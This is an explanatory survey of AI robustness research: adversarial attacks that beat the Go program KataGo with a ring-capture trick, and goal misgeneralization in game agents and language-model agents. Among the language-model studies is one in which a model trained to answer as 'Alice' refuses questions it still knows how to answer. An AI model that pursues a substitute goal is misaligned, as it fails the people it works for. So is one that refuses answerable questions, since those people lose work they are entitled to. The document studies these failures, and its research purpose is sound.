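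The adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, a search that would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

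Human amateurs could beat the adversary. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people used the same trick against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to the program's training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

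| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Ring positions in training | Trick involving two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
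| A different type of network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the attacker in the fourth row won 81% of games, but only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. But none of the defences gave the program a concept of a safe group that covered rings in general. To a human player, the new rings were only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against.

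KataGo's developer had suggested that the standard type of network judges safety by a local method that fails for large groups. The result with a different network makes this unlikely to explain the whole problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring, a program can wrongly judge rings to be safe without losing any games because of it.

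A lack of noise can't be the whole explanation either. Go had no more noise when KataGo lost than when it trained, and the rules hadn't changed. KataGo's training lacked counterexamples to its judgement of rings. A few random moves would seldom have supplied them, because a ring attack takes many coordinated moves. When researchers supplied counterexamples, the programs learned to handle those rings but remained vulnerable to others. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might protect the programs, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

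### Whether values can match when concepts don't

Suppose a person asks a Go program to keep its important groups safe. If the program's concept of "safe" includes a ring that is about to be captured, it may follow the instruction according to that concept and still lose the group. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that machines can't reliably learn what people value without taking account of the concepts people use. In their example, an observer who sees someone standing in a bike lane, and assumes that this person knows about bike lanes, might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

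The argument concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward they are pursuing. The usual method assumes that the person plans with the true transition function $T$. Rane and colleagues let the machine infer both the reward $R$ and the person's own simplified version of the world, $\tilde T$, from the observed behaviour $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

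The tests used small grid worlds with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some blocks had notches that a traveller could walk through, but some simulated travellers treated every block as solid. One of these travellers preferred pink but reached it in only one of three grids, because the routes to pink in the other two required walking through a notch. The usual method inferred with high confidence that the traveller preferred yellow. The method that also inferred $\tilde T$ correctly identified the preference for pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the other three scenarios, at least 98% of participants were right.

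Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much performance a machine can lose by ignoring the person's version of the world:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1.$$

This limit can be too loose to be informative. If a person wrongly believes that a single notch is solid, the last factor is 2, its largest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is then 180, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. A high limit therefore doesn't show that a serious loss will occur. In the experiments, the usual method made serious errors only where the missing concept changed which goal the traveller could reach. When a traveller preferred yellow, the method inferred this correctly whether or not the traveller understood notches.

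Matching concepts are therefore a prerequisite only in the sense that a machine must draw the distinctions that a person's preferences depend on. A robot that can't distinguish spilled milk from a dry floor won't learn to prefer the dry floor, however long it watches its owner clean. But not all of a machine's concepts have to match the person's. The mopping robot with the concept "anything the mop lifts" could still have the goal its designers intended.

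## Goal misgeneralization: skills that transfer while the goal does not

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting it only when they happened to bump into it. This pattern, in which skills transfer without the intended goal, defines goal misgeneralization.

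### How it differs from other failures

An agent in a new setting may lose its skills. If someone changes the contrast of the CoinRun image, for example, the agent no longer sees what it learned to respond to. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with an agent that still plays well but heads for the wrong place. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a more accurate model of the world would probably reduce failures of skill, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

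To make the difference exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. In the first, the policy is pursuing some reward function $R$. In the second it is a *device*, which follows a fixed rule $d$ and isn't aiming at anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

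$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more likely under the first explanation.

The researchers tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a walker that took the shortest route to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But the researchers had scripted both walkers, and they did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agents because it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

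*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that requires neither a reward nor an internal goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other goal.

A badly written reward is a separate problem. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly, because the game's code rewards touching the coin wherever it is. The distinction is less clear when nobody has decided what the reward should be in new situations. If a person had pressed a button after each successful training level, we couldn't tell from the record of button presses whether the reward was for touching the coin or for reaching the wall.

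An *ontological crisis* begins when an agent's own model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and then its goal no longer refers to anything.

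de Blanc's proposed solution is to translate the goal. In a small example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, and then discovers that there are five. Let $U$ give the value of each state in the old model, and let $\phi$ map each new state to old ones. The value of a new state $s$ is then $U(\phi(s))$, averaged where the match is uncertain. A program searched for the mapping that made the two models' predictions agree most closely. It matched each end of the corridor with the corresponding old end and split the middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells, so the agent would still want to stand at the right-hand end. The method is too slow for large models.

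The CoinRun agent has the same network before and after the coin moves, so its goal doesn't need to be translated into new concepts. A robot that keeps learning could have both problems. It might leave the simulator with a goal about blue patches, and later learn to model kitchens in terms of liquids and surfaces.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

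In another maze game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent couldn't rely on location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things, which the training reward didn't distinguish. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced their own maze agents more than colour did.

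An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal matches the reward imperfectly in training, as in the keys-and-chests game. The agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

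### Variety without counterexamples

All these agents trained on procedurally generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorizing button presses. Langosco and colleagues list this variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent needs general skills before it can use them to pursue the wrong goal.

The coin's position was the one feature that never varied. Two different goals therefore earned exactly the same reward in training, as with the blue spills in the simulated kitchen, and no amount of camera grain or random enemy movement would have separated them. Noise could affect which goal is easier to learn, but it might favor the wrong one. For example, grain that obscured the small coin more than the tall wall would make the wall an even better cue.

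Counterexamples are much more effective. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000), goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further. They also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it slightly less often, which suggests that they weren't completely indifferent to it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

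The counterexamples don't have to cover every position. In the same replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level. In the maze, the mouse improved as Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that a mouse can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there, which still earns full reward when the cheese has moved only a few squares.

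### Cases beyond these games

One of Shah and colleagues' examples arose unintentionally in someone else's research. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner often showed it the correct order. The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe the penalties, but it had never needed to use them to judge its partner.

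An agent's own success can also change its environment. In a small grid game, the agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Agents trained in games of 25 steps faced monsters almost the whole time. When the same agents played games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Training games of 100 steps included some time without monsters, which was enough to correct the behaviour.

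In another game, the agent earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. There was no separate test, and the failure appeared during training. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They showed it ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before answering. Every example had included at least one question.

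Their simplest case involves no neural network at all. An assistant tries to learn what Alice wants from two of her past bookings:

| Booking | Alice chose | Alice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | Non-stop, night, cost 7 | One stop, night, cost 4; one stop, day, cost 8 |
| Second | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | One stop, night, cost 5; one stop, day, cost 7 |

Alice's real preferences are $-\text{cost} - 5\,\text{stops} - 3\,\text{night}$, where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. But the assistant's formula, $\text{cost} - 5\,\text{stops} + 2\,\text{night}$, also ranks both of her choices first. If the options are a non-stop day flight for 4 and a non-stop night flight for 9, Alice's formula gives them −4 and −12, while the assistant's gives them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the flight she likes less. The data contained no errors, but it never included two non-stop flights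 at different prices.

### Goal or learned cue?

The CoinRun agent's behaviour can be described more simply as moving right and avoiding hazards. To test this against the idea that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it.

The agent's network also contained a *critic*, which estimates future reward during training, and its estimates didn't match what the agent did. In 950 images from different parts of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent went through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall. If the agent's goal is whatever its critic rates highly, the agent ran past its own goal. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned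 different substitutes for the coin.

The evidence for an internal goal is stronger in the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco's networks, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse chose the cheese in 71.4% of them, so guessing "cheese" every time would have been 71.4% accurate. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that the mouse reacts to cheese that looks close.

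The researchers found that activity in 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network followed the cheese's location. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The researchers could often redirect the mouse by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, although not to every location. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network evidently respond to it too.

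This network therefore has a concept of where the cheese is that its behaviour depends on. Its failures come from a competing attraction to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context. But the network is drawn to the cheese when the cheese looks close and to the corner otherwise, so it can also fairly be described as having learned two cues.

Brown and Young tested whether agents were consistent across many choices. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent pairs of objects from a set of 24. They scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object of a pair 89.73% of the time, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences. However, an agent that only added up its attraction to each shape and colour would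 also rank objects consistently, so coherent preferences are weak evidence that an agent represents an outcome and plans to bring it about.

When several goals fit an agent's training, the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the agent will tend to learn the simplest one, because more settings of the network's parameters would produce it. The post reports no experiments. It notes that parameters specify a policy, not a goal, so the argument must also assume that simple goals correspond to simple policies. One commenter thought the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than simplicity.

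In most of these games, an agent pursuing a goal would behave the same way as one following a cue, and Shah and colleagues' definition deliberately doesn't distinguish them. They even count an image classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow around them as having the goal of detecting snow. If someone hid the cue or blocked the usual way of reaching it, an agent that only follows cues would get lost, while one that represents an outcome could look for another way. The redirected mouse has some of this flexibility, since it finds its way through unfamiliar mazes to a location that the researchers chose. The CoinRun results can be explained without such flexibility.

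### Training on the levels that matter

Random placement works only if someone already suspects that position is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a method that searches for the important levels. An agent's *regret* in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible score and its own:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

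Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, which is 1, may stop at this mouse. But in the 1% of levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's regret is 1, the highest possible, so an adversary that picks the levels with the most regret would train it on those.

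Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi; \theta).$$

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret after deployment is also at most $\varepsilon$, whatever mix of these levels it meets.

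Real training only approximates this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested it in three grid games, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. With a fixed mix of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, where the fixed mix worked only at 10%, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

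That method calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely feasible. A practical substitute is the agent's highest score in the level so far. This substitute worked poorly in the keys-and-chests game, because an agent seldom gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce. The estimated regret was then too low in the levels that mattered most, and one regret-based method did worse than the fixed mix.

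The method also needs a reliable reward in the rare levels and a way to produce those levels. When no training level separated the two goals, the adversary succeeded only if it could edit levels to create ones that did.

### Asking which goal was meant

A learner can also keep several candidate goals and ask a person to choose. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm that does this in *CoinRun*. It is based on concept extrapolation, which means carrying a goal safely into a new context. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward there. The algorithm then produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at an example image for each and pick the intended goal, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent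 then trained for another 100,000 steps, using its own version of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent told which reward was meant | 71.70% |

The first row shows how easily an agent can get the coin by accident. Asking helped, but the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Unlike the ordinary agent, it had also practised on levels with moved coins. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so the result needs independent confirmation. The method can offer a person the right choice only if the intended goal is among the candidates.

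An agent might instead ask for help whenever it is unsure what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, letting a CoinRun agent consult a second agent that had trained with moved coins. This improved the score, but the first agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its next action.

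To find out why, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game image, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal activity, and asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

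This is hard to reconcile with *Understanding RL Vision*, which found a feature for coins in a similar network. Such a feature might respond to a coin only in its usual place by the wall, or a network might detect coins at an early stage and lose the information later. The contrast with the maze network is easier to explain. During training, the cheese moved around a small area, so the maze network had to find it, while the CoinRun agent never had to find the coin.

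### Later training and language models

If an agent has learned the wrong goal, further training on the right one may not fully remove it. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on another, and they stayed attracted to features of the first object even when the second didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new features. By analogy, a mopping robot that trained on simulated blue spills and then on real ones that were mostly blue might keep seeking out the colour and learn little else about spills.

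Language models can show a similar dependence on the training situation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a small model that would fail. They first trained it to imitate two characters equally often on multiple-choice questions that could each carry label A or label B. "Alice" answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while "Bob" does the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training had made the model answer as Alice, so it refused label B questions even though it still had the knowledge to answer them.

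Their mathematical account also bears on what happens when two behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$, and training changes only the weights. With $\bar r$ as the average reward of the whole mixture, the standard learning rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = w_i(r_i - \bar r) - w_j(r_j - \bar r).$$

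If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest reward, $r^*$, the right-hand side becomes $(w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r)$. The one that started with more weight therefore increases its lead as long as the mixture includes a policy that earns less. An agent that was slightly more inclined to run right than to seek the coin could end up strongly inclined to run right, even though both habits earned the same reward. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this is at most part of the explanation.

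A less contrived experiment, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), trained language-model agents to answer factual and mathematical questions using tools such as web search. The training prompts included superficial cues that usually appeared when a particular tool was needed. In tests where the cue appeared but the tool was unnecessary, unneeded tool calls rose by up to 39%. This happened only when the agent had already learned to use the tool reliably, which fits the idea that general skills have to come first. A reward that accounted for whether the tool was necessary largely removed the effect without reducing task performance.

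## Language-model agents trained on synthetic tools, users and worlds

The robots and game-playing agents described so far learned all their concepts from their training environments. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before it takes its first action, so it can explain what a refund is before it has handled one. Developers then train it to act by having it practise in synthetic environments, which are often as clean as the simulated kitchen.

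### How a language model practises

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that handles returns. Its developers build a database of invented orders, tools for reading and changing that database, and a scoring program. A second language model plays the customers. One practice attempt runs as follows:

1. The simulated customer, following hidden instructions, asks to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size.
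2. The agent asks a question or calls a tool, such as one that looks up the order.
3. The environment returns the customer's reply or the tool's output, and the agent carries on until the conversation ends.
4. The scoring program gives the attempt 1 if the database now looks as it would after a correct exchange, and 0 otherwise.

Besides saving time and money, synthetic environments protect real customers' privacy, as Li, Jin and colleagues point out in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Developers increasingly generate these environments automatically, either as program code or with a neural network that predicts what a tool or web page would return. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good ways to check that the generated environments are correct, but have done much less work on measuring how varied or realistic they are.

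A common training method is group relative policy optimization. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. If $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the attempt's *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The two successes count equally, even if the agent read the shop's returns policy in one and guessed in the other. As in CoinRun, two strategies that both work in training get the same reward.

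### What the model brings with it

The strongest reply to the worry about clean training is that a language model starts with human concepts. The mopping robot could learn what a spill is only from blue patches, whereas a language model was trained on people's writing about spilled milk, wet towels and dogs' water bowls. A few thousand clean practice tasks seem unlikely to erase the concepts it learned from that writing.

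The reply is plausible for boundary fit, because a model that talks sensibly about refunds must draw roughly the same distinctions as people. But a concept, in the sense used here, is a distinction that behaviour depends on, and later training can change which distinctions those are without erasing any knowledge. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model to answer as "Alice", and it refused questions that it still had the knowledge to answer. Training can also give an agent false expectations, such as that tools never fail, or replace the goal of satisfying the customer with that of producing a matching database.

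Some failures in a messy setting come from a lack of skill rather than a faulty concept. For example, an agent may recognize a temporary fault but mistype its second request. An agent that reports "this customer has no orders" whenever the database is down, however, confuses a failed lookup with an absence of orders. Test scores usually count both as errors, so the kinds of mistake matter as well as the totals.

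### Typos, misleading names and broken tools

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 199 single-request tasks from existing tests of tool use and disturbed them in 22 ways, each linked to a bug report from widely used agent software or to a published study. In one report, a user's typo ended up in a tool's name and crashed the program. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public, and 20 other models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

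| What the researchers disturbed | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Typos in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Information about tools | A wrong tool whose name suggests it is cheap or fast | About 40 points |
| Running of tools | The first call times out | About 30 points |

The first row supports the reply. Human writing is full of typos and paraphrases, so the models had met this kind of noise long before they learned to use tools. The last row is more useful for finding out what later training changes, because the researchers tested versions of one 3-billion-parameter model with different further training. Subtracting each version's loss from its undisturbed accuracy gives the following:

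| Further training in tool use | Accuracy without disturbances | Accuracy with runtime errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Clean reinforcement learning made the model slightly better when tools worked and worse when they failed. Two other small models given the same kind of training showed the same pattern, though their scores with failing tools fell only slightly (4.3 and 1.2 points). The damage from imitation is much too large to be chance. It probably occurs because clean examples never include a failed call, so a model that copies them never practises responding to one.

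The disturbed tasks in the last row contained typos, duplicate tools and misleading names, but no runtime errors. Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points after clean training and by 23.1 points after disturbed training, so Zhou, Yuan and colleagues report that disturbed training closed about 27% of the gap. But the drop was already 23.7 points before either kind of training, so disturbed training mostly avoided a weakness that clean training had introduced. It also raised accuracy with runtime errors by about four points over the starting model.

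Disturbed training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. After clean training, it failed 808 of the tests that included runtime errors. In 380 of these it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later, and in the other 428 it made a wrong call. After disturbed training, it stopped without a second call about 240 times and made about 462 wrong calls. The model was evidently more likely to try again, but not better at choosing the right call.

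The test rewards persistence. Every error affects only the first call, and a correct second call earns full marks. One of the errors is a refusal of access, which in a real office often means that the agent should stop and ask someone. An agent that retries after every error would do well here without distinguishing a busy server from a refusal of access.

Models also had trouble with misleading names, often choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency even when its description listed a higher cost. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 44.6 points to misleading names before tool training and 45.0 after reinforcement learning on clean tasks, so the clean tasks neither caused the problem nor corrected it. Learning from human text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the right cue. Training on typos and duplicate tools raised accuracy with misleading names from 18.8% to 23.0%,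 and adding misleading names to the training set raised it to 30.3%.

Larger models did not reliably lose less performance. Misleading names and runtime errors each hurt the 32-billion-parameter version of one model more than its 8-billion version. All the models with known sizes are small by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the best agents now in use would perform.

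### Adding noise on a schedule

Training only on clean tasks may weaken an agent's response to errors, so developers can add errors to the training. NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, adds two kinds of noise to synthetic customer-service tasks. Simulated users become vague, change their minds or include irrelevant details. Tools fail, return incomplete or misleading results, or surround the answer with unnecessary output. The customer's underlying goal stays the same, so the same program can still score the agent.

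Training begins without noise. The program then adds noise to some of the attempts at each task and compares their success rate with that of the clean attempts. When the difference falls below five percentage points, the program makes the noise more severe and adds it to more of the attempts, up to half of them.

The method also calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy ones does. In a single group, each success would have an advantage of 1. In separate groups, the noisy success has an advantage of 1.73 and each clean success 0.58, so the agent learns most from the rare success under noise.

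The table gives success rates on retail tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model. The middle row shows the best of three standard training methods, none of which used noise.

| Training | Noisy retail tasks | Clean retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 35.3% |
| Best method without noise | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| NoisyAgent | 36.4% | 47.6% |

The researchers tested models of two sizes on six kinds of task. NoisyAgent beat the best clean-trained model in all 12 noisy comparisons, by 1.25 to 6.5 points, and in all 12 clean ones, by 0.5 to 2 points. The 12 clean wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only two NoisyAgent models and a second training run might have reversed some of them. Still, they suggest that this kind of noise did no harm.

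Training with noise in every attempt hurt performance considerably. On food-delivery tasks, the agent succeeded in 13.25% of noisy tests, compared with 16% after training without noise and 21.5% with the full method. It also did worse in clean tests, scoring 14.75% against 21.25%. This resembles the Indoor-Training Effect, in which agents trained without noise can do better even in a noisy test, but here a mixture of clean and noisy practice did best.

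Unlike the persistent tool user, NoisyAgent made fewer tool calls. On noisy retail tasks it made 11.4 per conversation, compared with 13.7 after clean training, and it wrote about twice as much text. An agent can therefore score better under noise by trying again more often or by making fewer unnecessary calls, depending on what its environment rewards. The tests were also synthetic, with a language model playing the user and the same general kinds of noise as in training, so they don't show how the agent would handle real customers.

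### Training in fictional worlds

Making a training world more realistic is not always the best way to prepare an agent for the real one. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained models to search for information in worlds where every fact is invented. A program creates fictional people, links them by family and friendship, and writes an article about each from a template. It then generates questions with up to seven links, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", and calculates the exact answers. The agent sees only the question and has to find the right articles with a search tool.

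The researchers trained four models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters each on roughly 55,000 of these questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on 55,000 real questions about a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested all of them on real-world questions and scored the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

On three tests that use the same 2018 Wikipedia, every model scored higher after training on real questions than after training on fictional ones. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, averaged 30.8 before training, 52.2 after training on fictional questions and 56.7 after training on real ones, so the fictional questions produced more than four-fifths of the improvement that the real ones did. Some of the remaining difference may come from the style of the questions, because the real training set included questions from the same collection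 as one of the tests.

On three harder tests based on newer Wikipedia articles, the two Qwen models did better after training on fictional data than on real data. For the other two models, real data kept a smaller advantage, according to the paper's introduction. The result is less general than the paper's heading on out-of-domain tests suggests.

Removing real facts can help because the model can no longer earn reward by answering from memory. A model may already remember who directed a famous film. If it answers from memory during training, it earns the same reward as if it had looked the answer up, so training can strengthen both habits. In a fictional world, only searching works. Like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, the invented facts separate two strategies that the usual training data would reward equally.

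A pair of tests supports this explanation. Both use the same questions, but one replaces the real people, places and facts with invented ones. An agent that relies on memory should do better on the real version. The table shows how many points better each model did on that version.

| Model | Before training | After fictional training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.0 | −1.5 |
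| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points for the smaller Qwen model. Training on fictional data closed the gap for both Qwen models but made little difference for the other two, the only models for which real data kept its advantage.

The fictional worlds were clean in that their articles lacked the variety of human writing and their facts never conflicted. But the questions varied widely, and the worlds contained thousands of counterexamples to the rule that remembering is as good as searching. The trained agents also coped with a messier search index. Pooling the documents from all six tests, including near-duplicates with conflicting facts, lowered the larger Qwen model's average score only from 48.4 to 46.5.

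More complicated questions sometimes made training worse. In one version, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" Some conditions were so rare that the agent could paste the whole question into the search tool and get the right article straight away. With this shortcut available, the agent stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

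### A puzzle with hidden and changing rules

These training studies mostly used small models. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests larger ones. The agent has to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only a five-by-five window, which may misreport up to 20% of its squares. Some moves fail. Every 25 steps the environment can change how reliable actions are, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another square. Special tiles follow a hidden rule. Touching one may produce a key if the agent has plenty of energy, or a hazard if the agent has little energy and another hazard is next to the tile.

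With all these disturbances active, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of their 50 games at each of three grid sizes. The open model Qwen3 won 2% on the smallest grid and none on the two larger ones. It used much of its energy early in the game to touch things and rarely used any to look around first.

The main results have no clean version for comparison, so they don't show how much of the failure the disturbances caused. Some losses may have been bad luck, since a special tile produces a key at most half the time. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested the disturbances one at a time, and moderate noise sometimes seemed to help. But each of those results comes from five games, so one extra win raises a success rate by 20 percentage points.

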